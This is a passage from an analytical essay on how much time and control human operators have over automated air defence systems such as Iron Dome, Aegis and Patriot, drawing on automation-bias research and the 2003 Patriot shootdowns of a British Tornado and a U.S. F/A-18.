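Iron Dome's software predicts where each rocket will land. If a rocket is heading for open ground, the software does not recommend a shot, so the default is to hold fire. For rockets heading toward people, the accounts that Watts and Bode collected differ. In 2020, the U.S. Department of Defense described the system as always having a person in the loop. Early in its development, an Israeli official said it could work either with a person's approval or autonomously. Some analysts call it fully autonomous.

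In March 2018, Iron Dome fired three salvos at what turned out to be heavy machine-gun fire from Gaza. General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defenses, blamed "system over-sensitivity" and denied any human or technical error. "We had five seconds to decide," he said. Watts and Bode take this as the time allowed to authorize an interception, but he could equally have meant the time allowed to veto one.

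Haimovich defended the shots by arguing that maximizing defense "carries a price". A wasted interceptor costs money, but a rocket that lands on a town can kill people. With no friendly aircraft nearby, firing by default is easier to justify for Iron Dome than for Patriot. Watts and Bode's sources do not establish who on the crew sets the mode, which mode crews use in a heavy barrage, or how to stop an automatic engagement.

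Descriptions of Israel's longer-range Arrow system differ in a similar way. An early report emphasized that officers decided when to launch, unlike with Patriot in the Gulf War, but the manufacturer also advertises a fully automatic mode.

### Aborting a shot in flight

If the operator does nothing after launch, the interceptor always keeps going. A confirmation design therefore becomes a consent-by-default design as soon as the operator approves a shot.

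An abort requires both a working link and an interceptor that can destroy itself or turn away on command. Hawley confirms that Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight. The interceptor in the failed Aegis test of 2017 could apparently destroy itself in flight. The head of the agency that developed India's ballistic missile defense described it as so automated that people would need to intervene only to abort the mission.

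Britain's Sea Ceptor missile has a two-way data link that could carry an abort command, but having the link does not mean the missile accepts one. Crews firing guns or self-guiding missiles such as Stinger cannot abort a shot after firing. Some gun rounds self-destruct in the air, but they do so automatically rather than on command.

The time available for an abort is at most the interceptor's flight time, R/u. At the speeds and distances assumed earlier, a gun round takes about 1 second to reach a rocket 1 kilometer away, a ship's interceptor takes 7 seconds to reach a sea-skimmer at 5 kilometers, and a battery's interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach a ballistic missile at 15 kilometers. A larger interceptor averaging 2,000 meters per second needs 50 seconds to cover 100 kilometers, and one fired at an intercontinental missile might fly for 10 minutes. If a crew needs 5 seconds to notice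 a mistake and another 5 to give the order, the ship's interceptor hits before its crew can stop it, while the battery's crew gives the order with 5 seconds left.

Those times apply to a launch at the last useful moment. If the crew fires earlier, the interceptor meets the threat farther out and flies longer. Suppose a ship launches ten seconds after it detects the subsonic sea-skimmer. The interceptor meets the missile about 25 seconds later, nearly 18 kilometers away. Even if the crew aborts just before the interceptor hits, they have almost 40 seconds left to launch another.

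Against the supersonic missile, an interceptor launched at ten seconds flies for about 12 seconds, but the last chance to launch a second one comes 9 seconds into that flight. A crew that wrongly aborts after that point has only its close-in weapons left. Firing early and aborting if necessary can therefore give the crew more time to think about a slow missile, though it uses up an interceptor, but it gives much less extra time against a fast one. It also means that if an uncertain operator does nothing, the interceptor hits the target.

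### The catalogue of 28 systems

Much of the public information for comparing these systems comes from Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air defense systems. Eleven are close-in systems, eleven defend a wider area, and six work mainly against ballistic missiles. At least sixty countries have operated one or more of them. Each entry covers the system's history, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could find the figures, they also recorded the system's response time and how many targets it can track or engage at once, as rough signs of how hard it would be for a person to keep up.

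The systems in the catalogue were chosen to cover all three types, the main manufacturing countries and the period since the 1970s. Phalanx and Iron Dome, which campaigners had considered unproblematic, were deliberately included, as were systems that had shot down airliners. This selection makes the catalogue useful for comparing designs, but it cannot show how common each default is or how often automated systems fail.

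Automatic operation is decades old and fairly common. Modernized versions of several close-in systems from around 1980 are still in service and can track and target automatically. Five of the eleven close-in systems have reported response times of around six seconds, and Bode and Watts doubt that anyone could deliberate properly in that time.

However, a short response time does not mean that a system fires by default. Britain's Rapier, one of the five, does not fire if the operator does nothing. According to the catalogue, the operator finds the target through an optical sight, follows it with a joystick and fires once the track is steady.

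At least one entry also goes beyond its evidence. It lists the operator of France's Crotale NG as having a "time-restricted veto", but the passage it quotes is about overriding the software's choice of sensor, not stopping a shot.

Bode and Watts conclude that upgrades have gradually reduced the operator's role and made human control less meaningful. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence that automatic modes exist. An upgrade made Goalkeeper faster at detecting targets and switching between them, but the technical details are unknown. Bode and Watts could not determine whether a new software architecture for Aegis had led to more automation. They found little about automation in China's HQ-9, South Korea's KM-SAM or Britain's Sky Sabre.

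Bode and Watts describe the entries as "more indicative rather than as definite" and explain why. Their information comes from manufacturers, defense ministries, think tanks, the press and other databases. Manufacturers may exaggerate what their products can do, and neither they nor ministries are likely to publicize failed tests. The word "autonomous" sometimes means only that a system can work without a connection to the wider air defense network. Rules of engagement change with the situation and are hard to find out, so a weapon may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom use.

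### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American policy still permits both defaults. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The relevant Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in 2023.

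*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so it calls for certification before the military awards a contract. Patriot's long dependence on logic from Safeguard supports this argument. Aegis is a partial exception because crews write new firing rules before they deploy, but they can do so only because its designers made it possible.

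The four settings that Scharre described in 2018 may not work the same way on every Aegis ship. The Navy tested several variants of the Aegis software in fiscal year 2024, according to *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E).

Patriot and other Army systems are also getting new interceptors. Lockheed Martin presented a "baby Patriot" missile in July 2026, at a time when Ukraine and other countries urgently wanted more interceptors, as reported by Tucker (2026), in *Lockheed Martin unveils baby Patriot missile to address urgent gap*. The Army is pursuing a wider variety of interceptors for launchers it already has, according to Trevithick (2026), in *The Days Of Army Air Defense Systems Firing Just One Type Of...*

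The mode and the control software determine what the system does when the operator does nothing, so a new interceptor doesn't necessarily change that. It can change how long the interceptor flies and whether the crew can abort it. If a battery fires several types of interceptor, the same "hold fire" order may stop some and not others.

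## What can a person judge in five, ten or sixty seconds?

To use a veto well, an operator has to notice an alert, read the software's label, look for evidence that doesn't depend on that label, decide, and act. An operator who only reacts skips the search for evidence, which takes up most of the time, and so leaves the software's judgment unchecked.

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues found little research on how operators supervise air defense systems in their study of Patriot crews, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). The most detailed timings come from research on automated cars, where a driver who has been reading or resting may have to take over at short notice.

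### Reacting and evaluating

Drivers react quickly to an alert. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator study in which drivers looked up from another task after about half a second, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds.

Drivers took longer to understand the traffic around them. Lu and colleagues showed 34 drivers, aged 20 to 31, animated clips of a three-lane highway seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted from 1 to 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, the drivers placed the cars on a map and marked how fast each was going relative to their own. They made fewer mistakes about the number and position of cars after longer clips, but the improvement leveled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Mistakes about relative speed were still falling at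 20 seconds.

In another simulator study, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers had to take control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. According to Lu and colleagues, these drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control throughout.

An air defense operator should be faster than a driver at some of this because the display already shows the tracks from above and the system calculates their speeds. An attentive crew may also have watched the same airspace for an hour before the alert. But position and speed often don't show whose aircraft a track is, and a bored crew late in a shift may be no better prepared than a driver looking up from a book.

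The table gives a rough time budget for one track. The times for reading and deciding are assumptions, and the others come from the driving studies.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 0.5 s | Drivers' first look up |
| Read the label | 1–2 s | Assumption |
| Find other evidence | 7–12 s | Drivers' grasp of where the other cars were |
| Decide | 1–3 s | Assumption |
| Act | 1 s | Time from drivers' first look to hands on the wheel |

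Noticing, reading and acting take about 3 seconds together. The full sequence takes about 11 to 19.

In five seconds, a proposed legal minimum for human review, an operator who already knows where to look can therefore read the label and glance at one other item, such as the reply to an IFF query. Ten seconds is enough for one or two such checks, but not for working out an unfamiliar situation. In sixty seconds, an operator can evaluate one track properly and still call another unit, or evaluate three to five tracks in a row without calling anyone. In the earlier example, a crew could therefore evaluate the subsonic sea-skimmer (64 seconds) but only react to the supersonic one (9 seconds).

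A minute can still be too short if nobody suspects a problem. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew was short of time after accepting a last-minute change of approach. They entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, but the flight computer selected a different beacon and turned the plane almost completely around. The crew needed nearly a minute to realize they were flying the wrong way, and the plane hit a mountain.

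### Consent and exception

Psychologists call it "management by consent" when a system acts only after a person approves, and "management by exception" when it acts unless a person objects. In one experiment on management by consent, 30 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either because an instruction had incompatible goals or because the plane's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots could refuse the proposed action.

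*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots often missed conflicts and so didn't make informed decisions about what the machine proposed. Time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, low trust in the automation all made detection worse, so distrusting a machine evidently isn't enough for a person to know where to look for its mistakes.

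Among conflicts in how the automation carried out an instruction, pilots were most likely to miss those where it did more than they expected. According to Olson's later review, this happens because pilots of highly automated planes tend to check the readings that would confirm what they expect instead of scanning all their instruments. For example, some flight computers delete the stored altitude limits when the pilot changes the landing runway. Pilots don't expect this, so they often don't check for it. A comparable mistake in air defense would be failing to notice that the system is engaging a second track, which nobody has looked at, as well as the missile everyone is watching.

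This supports Bode and Watts's argument that a person's approval may involve very little judgment. But the experiment tested only consent, so it can't show whether consent is better than exception. Most of the 206 airline pilots in one survey strongly preferred consent because it kept them in control, though high workload and time pressure shifted their preference toward exception.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, asked working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve simulated incidents under a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, when there was little evidence of trouble. If they waited for better evidence, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. An automatic alarm didn't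 solve this, because its designers had to pick a threshold in advance, and the alarm usually went off too early or too late.

The evidence is an analysis of how professionals reasoned, not a count of errors, and the controllers had a harder job than an operator who only has to stop a launch. But the operator faces the same dilemma, because vetoing at the first doubt may stop a good shot, and waiting to be sure may mean the interceptor has already launched.

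Time pressure also changes how people use evidence. Olson summarizes research showing that hurried people consider less information or consider it less carefully, give more weight to the sources they think most important, and stick to one strategy. An air defense operator is likely to treat the software's label as the most important source, even though the label is what the operator is supposed to be checking.

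### How readily do people accept a wrong label?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish between following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. They add that time limits and stress can make the bias worse or better, depending on the task.

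*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest experiment on a military version of the problem. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries each identified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

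Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. They did so about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having less time. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance, so most of them lacked skill rather than time.

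In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were right in 77 percent of their practice rounds and the civilians in 52 percent.

The cadets were also less likely to follow bad advice. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer, compared with 18.2 percent for civilians. The estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and familiarity with AI. They can't establish that West Point's training made the difference, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

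These percentages also understate how often a wrong identification would go uncorrected, because they count only people who changed their minds. They leave out cadets who misidentified the aircraft at first and then saw the AI make the same mistake.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. The figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust of the AI, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. It is based on 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524).

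The experiment's conditions differed from an air defense crew's in several ways. The cadets looked at one still picture at a time, had nobody to consult, and earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course grade. They also formed their own opinion before they saw the advice. An operator usually sees the label first, which makes an independent opinion harder to form.

The AI in the experiment was also wrong half the time, whereas crews work with software that is usually right. That reliability can make them worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

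In tests of a decision aid for the U.S. Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, controllers choosing new targets did not necessarily perform better with higher levels of automation. In another experiment, people planning Tomahawk strikes used the automation more often when they were short of time, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly.

Deferring to the software is sometimes the better choice. Suppose that 1 percent of its hostile labels are wrong, and that an operator judging alone correctly identifies 90 percent of both hostile and friendly tracks. In 1,000 engagements, the operator would object to 9 of the 10 mistaken shots but also to 99 of the 990 good ones, so only one objection in twelve would be correct. Acting on every objection would reduce the total harm only if shooting at a friendly aircraft were more than 11 times as bad as letting a missile through. If the two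 mistakes were equally bad, the vetoes would do more good than harm only if the operator misjudged fewer than 1 in 100 real threats.

An operator who has only a vague doubt after five seconds may therefore be right to let the shot go ahead. More time helps if the operator can use it to find evidence strong enough to outweigh the software's good record, such as a reply from the aircraft, but it may not help if the operator only keeps looking at the same track.

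### What experts recognize at a glance

Experienced people may not need to go through the steps one by one. An experienced pilot, for example, can look outside and recognize when to start descending, which a novice would calculate. On this view, a trained crew can judge in a few seconds what would take a student a minute.

Lu and colleagues cite an experiment that offers some support for this. Radiologists who saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second detected 70 percent of obvious cancers and 30 percent of subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 percent. Trained people can evidently take in a great deal in a quarter of a second, but the radiologists missed many cancers, even obvious ones, that they would have found with more time.

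Radiologists can spot cancer at a glance because it is visible in the image. A ballistic missile's flight path is also distinctive, so an experienced operator may need only a glance to confirm that a track looks like one. But a friendly jet with a broken IFF transponder may fly much like an enemy jet, leaving no pattern to tell them apart. Skill at reading tracks also can't expose a software error that makes a false track look exactly like a real one. Fast expert judgment therefore works best where the software is also likely to be right, and worst in the ambiguous cases where people most want a human check.

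Recognition also takes practice on many cases with known answers. Radiologists see cancers regularly, but mislabeled friendly aircraft are rare, so crews see them mostly in exercises. The people at the console also aren't always the experts. The 15 operators Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, while the eight trainers averaged 13.

### Patriot crews

Laboratory studies of one person at a screen leave out the help a Patriot operator gets from others. Each battery's control station has a three-person crew, including an officer and an assistant who operate the system, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Most of the 29 soldiers in the interviews didn't consider identifying tracks a problem if the crew followed its procedures, and some pointed out that no soldier had to identify a track alone.

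But a team's checks take time and can fail at the same time. The soldiers expected trouble with identification when the crew lost its main communications link, or had to handle several tracks, faults and orders at once. They also described "attentional tunneling", in which an operator spends so long trying to understand one piece of information that other tasks go undone. Crew members sometimes have to take over each other's jobs, and someone who doesn't know the second job well may simply accept what the system recommends.

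Drzymala and colleagues asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias came second to last, at 3.0. Most soldiers thought the Army's warnings about mistaken shots had stopped them from just going along with the system. The warrant officers, who specialize in the system's technical side, worried about automation bias more than the other soldiers did, though the groups were too small for a proper comparison.

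Interviews can't establish how often these soldiers would accept a wrong label, and people are poor judges of their own biases. But the ranking suggests that ignorance explains some failures that look like complacency. An operator who doesn't know how a fault affects the radar has no reason to question what the radar shows, and more time in an emergency wouldn't fix that.

Real crews also face long watches, which most experiments leave out. Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Attention falls when there is too little to do as well as when there is too much, and the more experienced soldiers associated long watches with greater reliance on the automation. Training for this is difficult because operators rarely monitor the system for so long before they deploy. Tests in which alerts come every minute therefore probably overstate how well an operator would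 judge an alert after waiting eleven hours for it.

Real danger could improve or worsen performance. A soldier has far more reason to be careful than a cadet working for bonus points. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that accidents remain possible even in organizations that work hard to prevent overreliance, especially when people are under stress.

### Interface and training changes

Extra warning time has some of the clearest measured benefits. In one driving study that Lu and colleagues cite, few drivers got past a hazard safely with 2 seconds' notice, but drivers with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. A missile defense crew can get the same benefit only from earlier detection or from software that shows a doubtful track sooner.

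Keeping people involved in routine steps can also help. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about the state of their aircraft. They were less likely to notice when an instruction told them to "descend" to an altitude above them, and they were slower to correct the unexpected climb. Entering the instruction by hand took extra work but made pilots read it. Automation doesn't always have this effect. Other studies found that it could help pilots detect failures when it reduced their workload without hiding what the system was doing.

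Screen layout also matters. In another simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. This result doesn't show how much a better display would help.

Adding warnings is a less certain remedy. After investigators linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot, the company updated its software in December 2023 with more prominent alerts and extra checks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that the effect was still unclear in 2024 and that regulators had opened an investigation into the update. In the first fatal American crash with Autopilot, the driver had ignored several alerts.

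People rely more on a system when they are told it has been thoroughly tested. Cadets in the West Point experiment changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when told that testing was still going on. It was sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but doing so didn't necessarily make the cadets more accurate, since the advice described as tested was wrong just as often.

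People who know a little about AI may defer to it more than people who know almost nothing. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. They compared different people and did not train anyone, so this is only a hint that a short introductory course could make operators too trusting.

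For Patriot, Drzymala and colleagues propose seven changes. They include teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, not just which controls to use, practicing difficult scenarios as a team away from the console, and grading supervision skills as well as whether the crew hit the missile. The changes match what the soldiers said they lacked, but the researchers did not test whether they improve decisions.

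Romeo and Conti concluded in a 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that the most effective designs get people to question the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely.

Independent checking takes several seconds. A crew has that long against a subsonic cruise missile, but not against a rocket or a supersonic sea-skimmer. Against the last two, the crew has to do most of its checking before the alert, by learning the local air traffic and agreeing which single piece of evidence would be enough to stop a shot.

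## Could the Patriot crews of 2003 have stopped the shootdowns?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on March 22 and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three airmen. In each case the system displayed an incoming missile, and people who could have stopped the shot did not.

Patriot was in Iraq to stop missiles, not aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the system's job as defense against ballistic missiles, plus self-defense against anti-radiation missiles. A stricter rule about shooting at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because both crews believed they were facing a missile.

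### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, while a Patriot crew in Kuwait watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the jet began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

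Much had gone wrong before the symbol appeared. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower, to match the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without it. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, but if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have answered the simpler query either.

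The crew's IFF check was also weaker than it looked, because Patriot's software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. An operator who read the label and then saw that the aircraft had not replied might have counted these as two independent pieces of evidence, even though the label was partly based on the missing reply. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis, points out that the battery relied on this one source of identification.

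The crew could not easily get a second opinion because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board thought that with a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The crew had about one minute, according to the board, which concluded that if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They only had to hold fire until the label changed, without working out for themselves what the object was. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms. The board nevertheless called them fully trained, while the coroner at the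 British inquest called them inadequately trained, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). Both descriptions can be true of soldiers who had completed a course that neglected false alarms.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, because by the estimates given earlier, a crew has only about 6 to 35 seconds to decide how to respond to an anti-radiation missile. The board's summary does not specify how long this crew would have had to wait for the label to change. Waiting 10 seconds might have added little risk, but waiting 50 would have meant risking their lives on the assumption that the system was wrong.

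A lack of time therefore probably did not doom the Tornado. Better information would have saved it most surely, since a working transponder would have prevented the label, but the crew could not fix that in a minute. They could have waited, but their training pushed them to fire. The board's summary does not specify which mode they were using.

### Ten seconds or one minute?

ARI's 2026 article *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives a much shorter time. According to the article, the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the Tornado and the interceptor's impact, and so was only nominally in control. ARI makes the same claim in its longer policy paper, citing Hawley's *Patriot Wars*.

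The figure probably comes from Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users. Hawley mentions in passing that decision times against ballistic missiles are very short, and gives "less than 10 seconds" for the Tornado as an example. His figure is the time to decide, whereas ARI describes the time from detection to impact, which would also have to include tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight.

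ARI's version is barely physically possible. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, or about 5.5 kilometers. Even if the jet had been directly overhead, an interceptor averaging 1,000 meters per second would have needed 5.5 seconds to reach it. That leaves less than 5 seconds for the radar to detect the jet, the software to track and classify it, and the crew to query it and launch.

Hawley's figure and the board's are harder to reconcile. The crew may have had a minute and used only ten seconds of it, or they may have had ten seconds left once they finished the identification steps. Hawley had read documents from the official inquiries, so his figure deserves some weight, but he does not explain it. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, and it was writing specifically about how long the crew had to decide. One minute is the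 better-supported answer. (McCarthy also gives a minute, but he took it from the board's summary.)

The difference affects ARI's proposal for a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. ARI accepts that the Tornado case does not prove five seconds would have been enough. If the crew had a minute, they already had twelve times the proposed minimum.

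The proposal would also exempt systems that engage incoming munitions, but the crew's screen showed the Tornado as one. An exemption that depends on the software's classification does not protect aircraft that the software misclassifies.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each track. In effect, the system now needed a person's approval to fire, given by ordering a launcher readied, whereas before it would fire unless someone stopped it.

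But that approval looked like a preparatory step. In semi-automatic mode, a crew can order its launchers readied and then decide whether to fire, but in automatic mode the same order lets the software fire at any target it has already chosen.

On April 2, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to its headquarters, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported the missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators at all three places more confident, according to the summary of the military investigation in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

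The two batteries' agreement was good evidence only if their reports were independent. Hawley writes that investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If one source of interference misled both batteries, the second report increased confidence in the track but provided no further evidence that it was real.

The tactical director, who supervised the engagement from battalion headquarters, then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted the batteries prepared, and either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired, killing the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

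Other accounts leave some doubt about whether the launch was unintended. The Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's summary more exactly: the center ordered the battery "to launch status", and two interceptors launched. The summary adds that the soldiers had not followed the proper procedures for obtaining that status. This fits Hawley's account, but the summary also says the center's staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which sounds like a decision to fire.

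Hawley studied the case for the Army and gives the more detailed explanation, so the launch was probably a mistake about the mode. If the director did mean to fire, then someone took the second look but was misled by the track.

Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue*, citing unnamed Army sources, that the crew could also have pressed a tab on the console to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone looked at the data. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion but had left this battery, Echo, before the shootdown.

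His sources also described a crew that stopped a shot. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen showed White's wingman first as an unknown object and then as a ballistic missile. Alpha was farther from the front and had more time. Its officers examined the flight data and held fire, despite orders to launch. The next day, Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with headquarters. The crew had the authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system.

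If these accounts are right, Patriot crews could overrule a false label when they had time to look at the data or good reason to doubt it. Echo's crew also had some reason for doubt before the shootdown. Riggs had seen false missile tracks on the battalion's screens in the weeks before the invasion, and the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. But the April 2 track looked more convincing than the earlier ones, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position.

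The speed data might not have saved White. In 2007 Hawley said the system had misclassified a jet as a ballistic missile. The data would probably have exposed that error. Ten years later he described a false track with no missile behind it. In that account, the interceptor turned on its own seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be there. A false track might have shown a missile's speed, so checking the speed could have seemed to confirm that the target was a missile. Riggs's sources told him that the battalion's data recorders were not working, which made the events nearly impossible to reconstruct accurately.

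The crew had little realistic chance of aborting the shot. White radioed that he had seen two launches, and the interceptors destroyed his plane less than ten seconds later, according to his father. A crew that needed 5 seconds to notice the mistake and 5 to give the order would have been too late. An Army board later concluded that the director had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch, but Hawley attributes that judgment to hindsight.

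In the F/A-18 case, the most immediate obstacle to stopping the shootdown was the mode, which turned an order to prepare into a launch and removed whatever seconds remained for checking. Had the launchers only become ready, the crew might well have fired anyway, because holding fire would still have required someone to doubt a track that three stations had reported, with the missile apparently seconds away.

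### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, were fratricides. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

The rate is much lower from a pilot's point of view, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The 18 percent figure is more relevant to a veto, because an operator needs to know how often the system is wrong when it is about to fire.

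At that rate, an operator's objection is much more likely to be right than in the earlier example, where 1 percent of hostile labels were wrong. Suppose again that an operator judging alone identifies 90 percent of both hostile and friendly tracks correctly. In 11 engagements like these, the operator would object on average to 1.8 of the 2 bad shots and 0.9 of the 9 good ones. Two in three objections would be right, compared with one in twelve before.

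Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise error rate. Treated as a random sample, they are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 52 percent. The count also includes only cases in which a battery fired. It leaves out Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire and the false tracks that other crews recognized, so the share of wrong labels on crews' screens may have been higher than 18 percent.

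The crews had little reason to expect so many errors. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify tracks, but Hawley found that operator training never covered this. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not a war with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

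### Moving the authority to fire

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. A battery could engage a track only if the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved it. The new rule probably took some time to reach every unit, since Echo's crew reportedly still had permission to fire the next day.

The rule would probably have saved the Tornado. The battery had no direct link to its own battalion headquarters, let alone to the Air Force, and it could not have fired without an answer. In the F/A-18 case, the two batteries and their headquarters lacked a view of the airspace that did not depend on Patriot's radars, and the Air Force could have provided one. But a rule about permission could not by itself prevent an accidental launch, because someone who ordered the launchers to ready without realizing that this would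 launch a missile would not have known to ask.

Hawley objected that the rule took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask for permission when the target is a ballistic missile. The earlier estimate for a short-range ballistic missile leaves about 25 seconds to decide. If the request and the reply take 5 seconds each, and the Air Force controller needs the estimated 11 to 19 seconds to check one track properly, the answer arrives after 21 to 29 seconds. A controller who only read the label could answer in about 13 seconds, but would add little to the crew's own judgment. The objection is weaker for longer windows.

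Faster communications could save some of this time. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connect Patriot battalions to the headquarters with authority over identification and engagement. The Army also tested a larger battalion-level fire coordination center because it no longer considered a crew of two in a van viable for running an engagement. Hawley noted that the center's ability to improve decisions quickly enough would have to be proven. In the 2006 test, which also included new software, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

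Hawley reported that by 2017 Patriot training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught students to question the system's labels. He still considered the training too short. The war never tested his objection to the Air Force's rule, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage.

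## Do longer decision windows prevent mistaken shootdowns?

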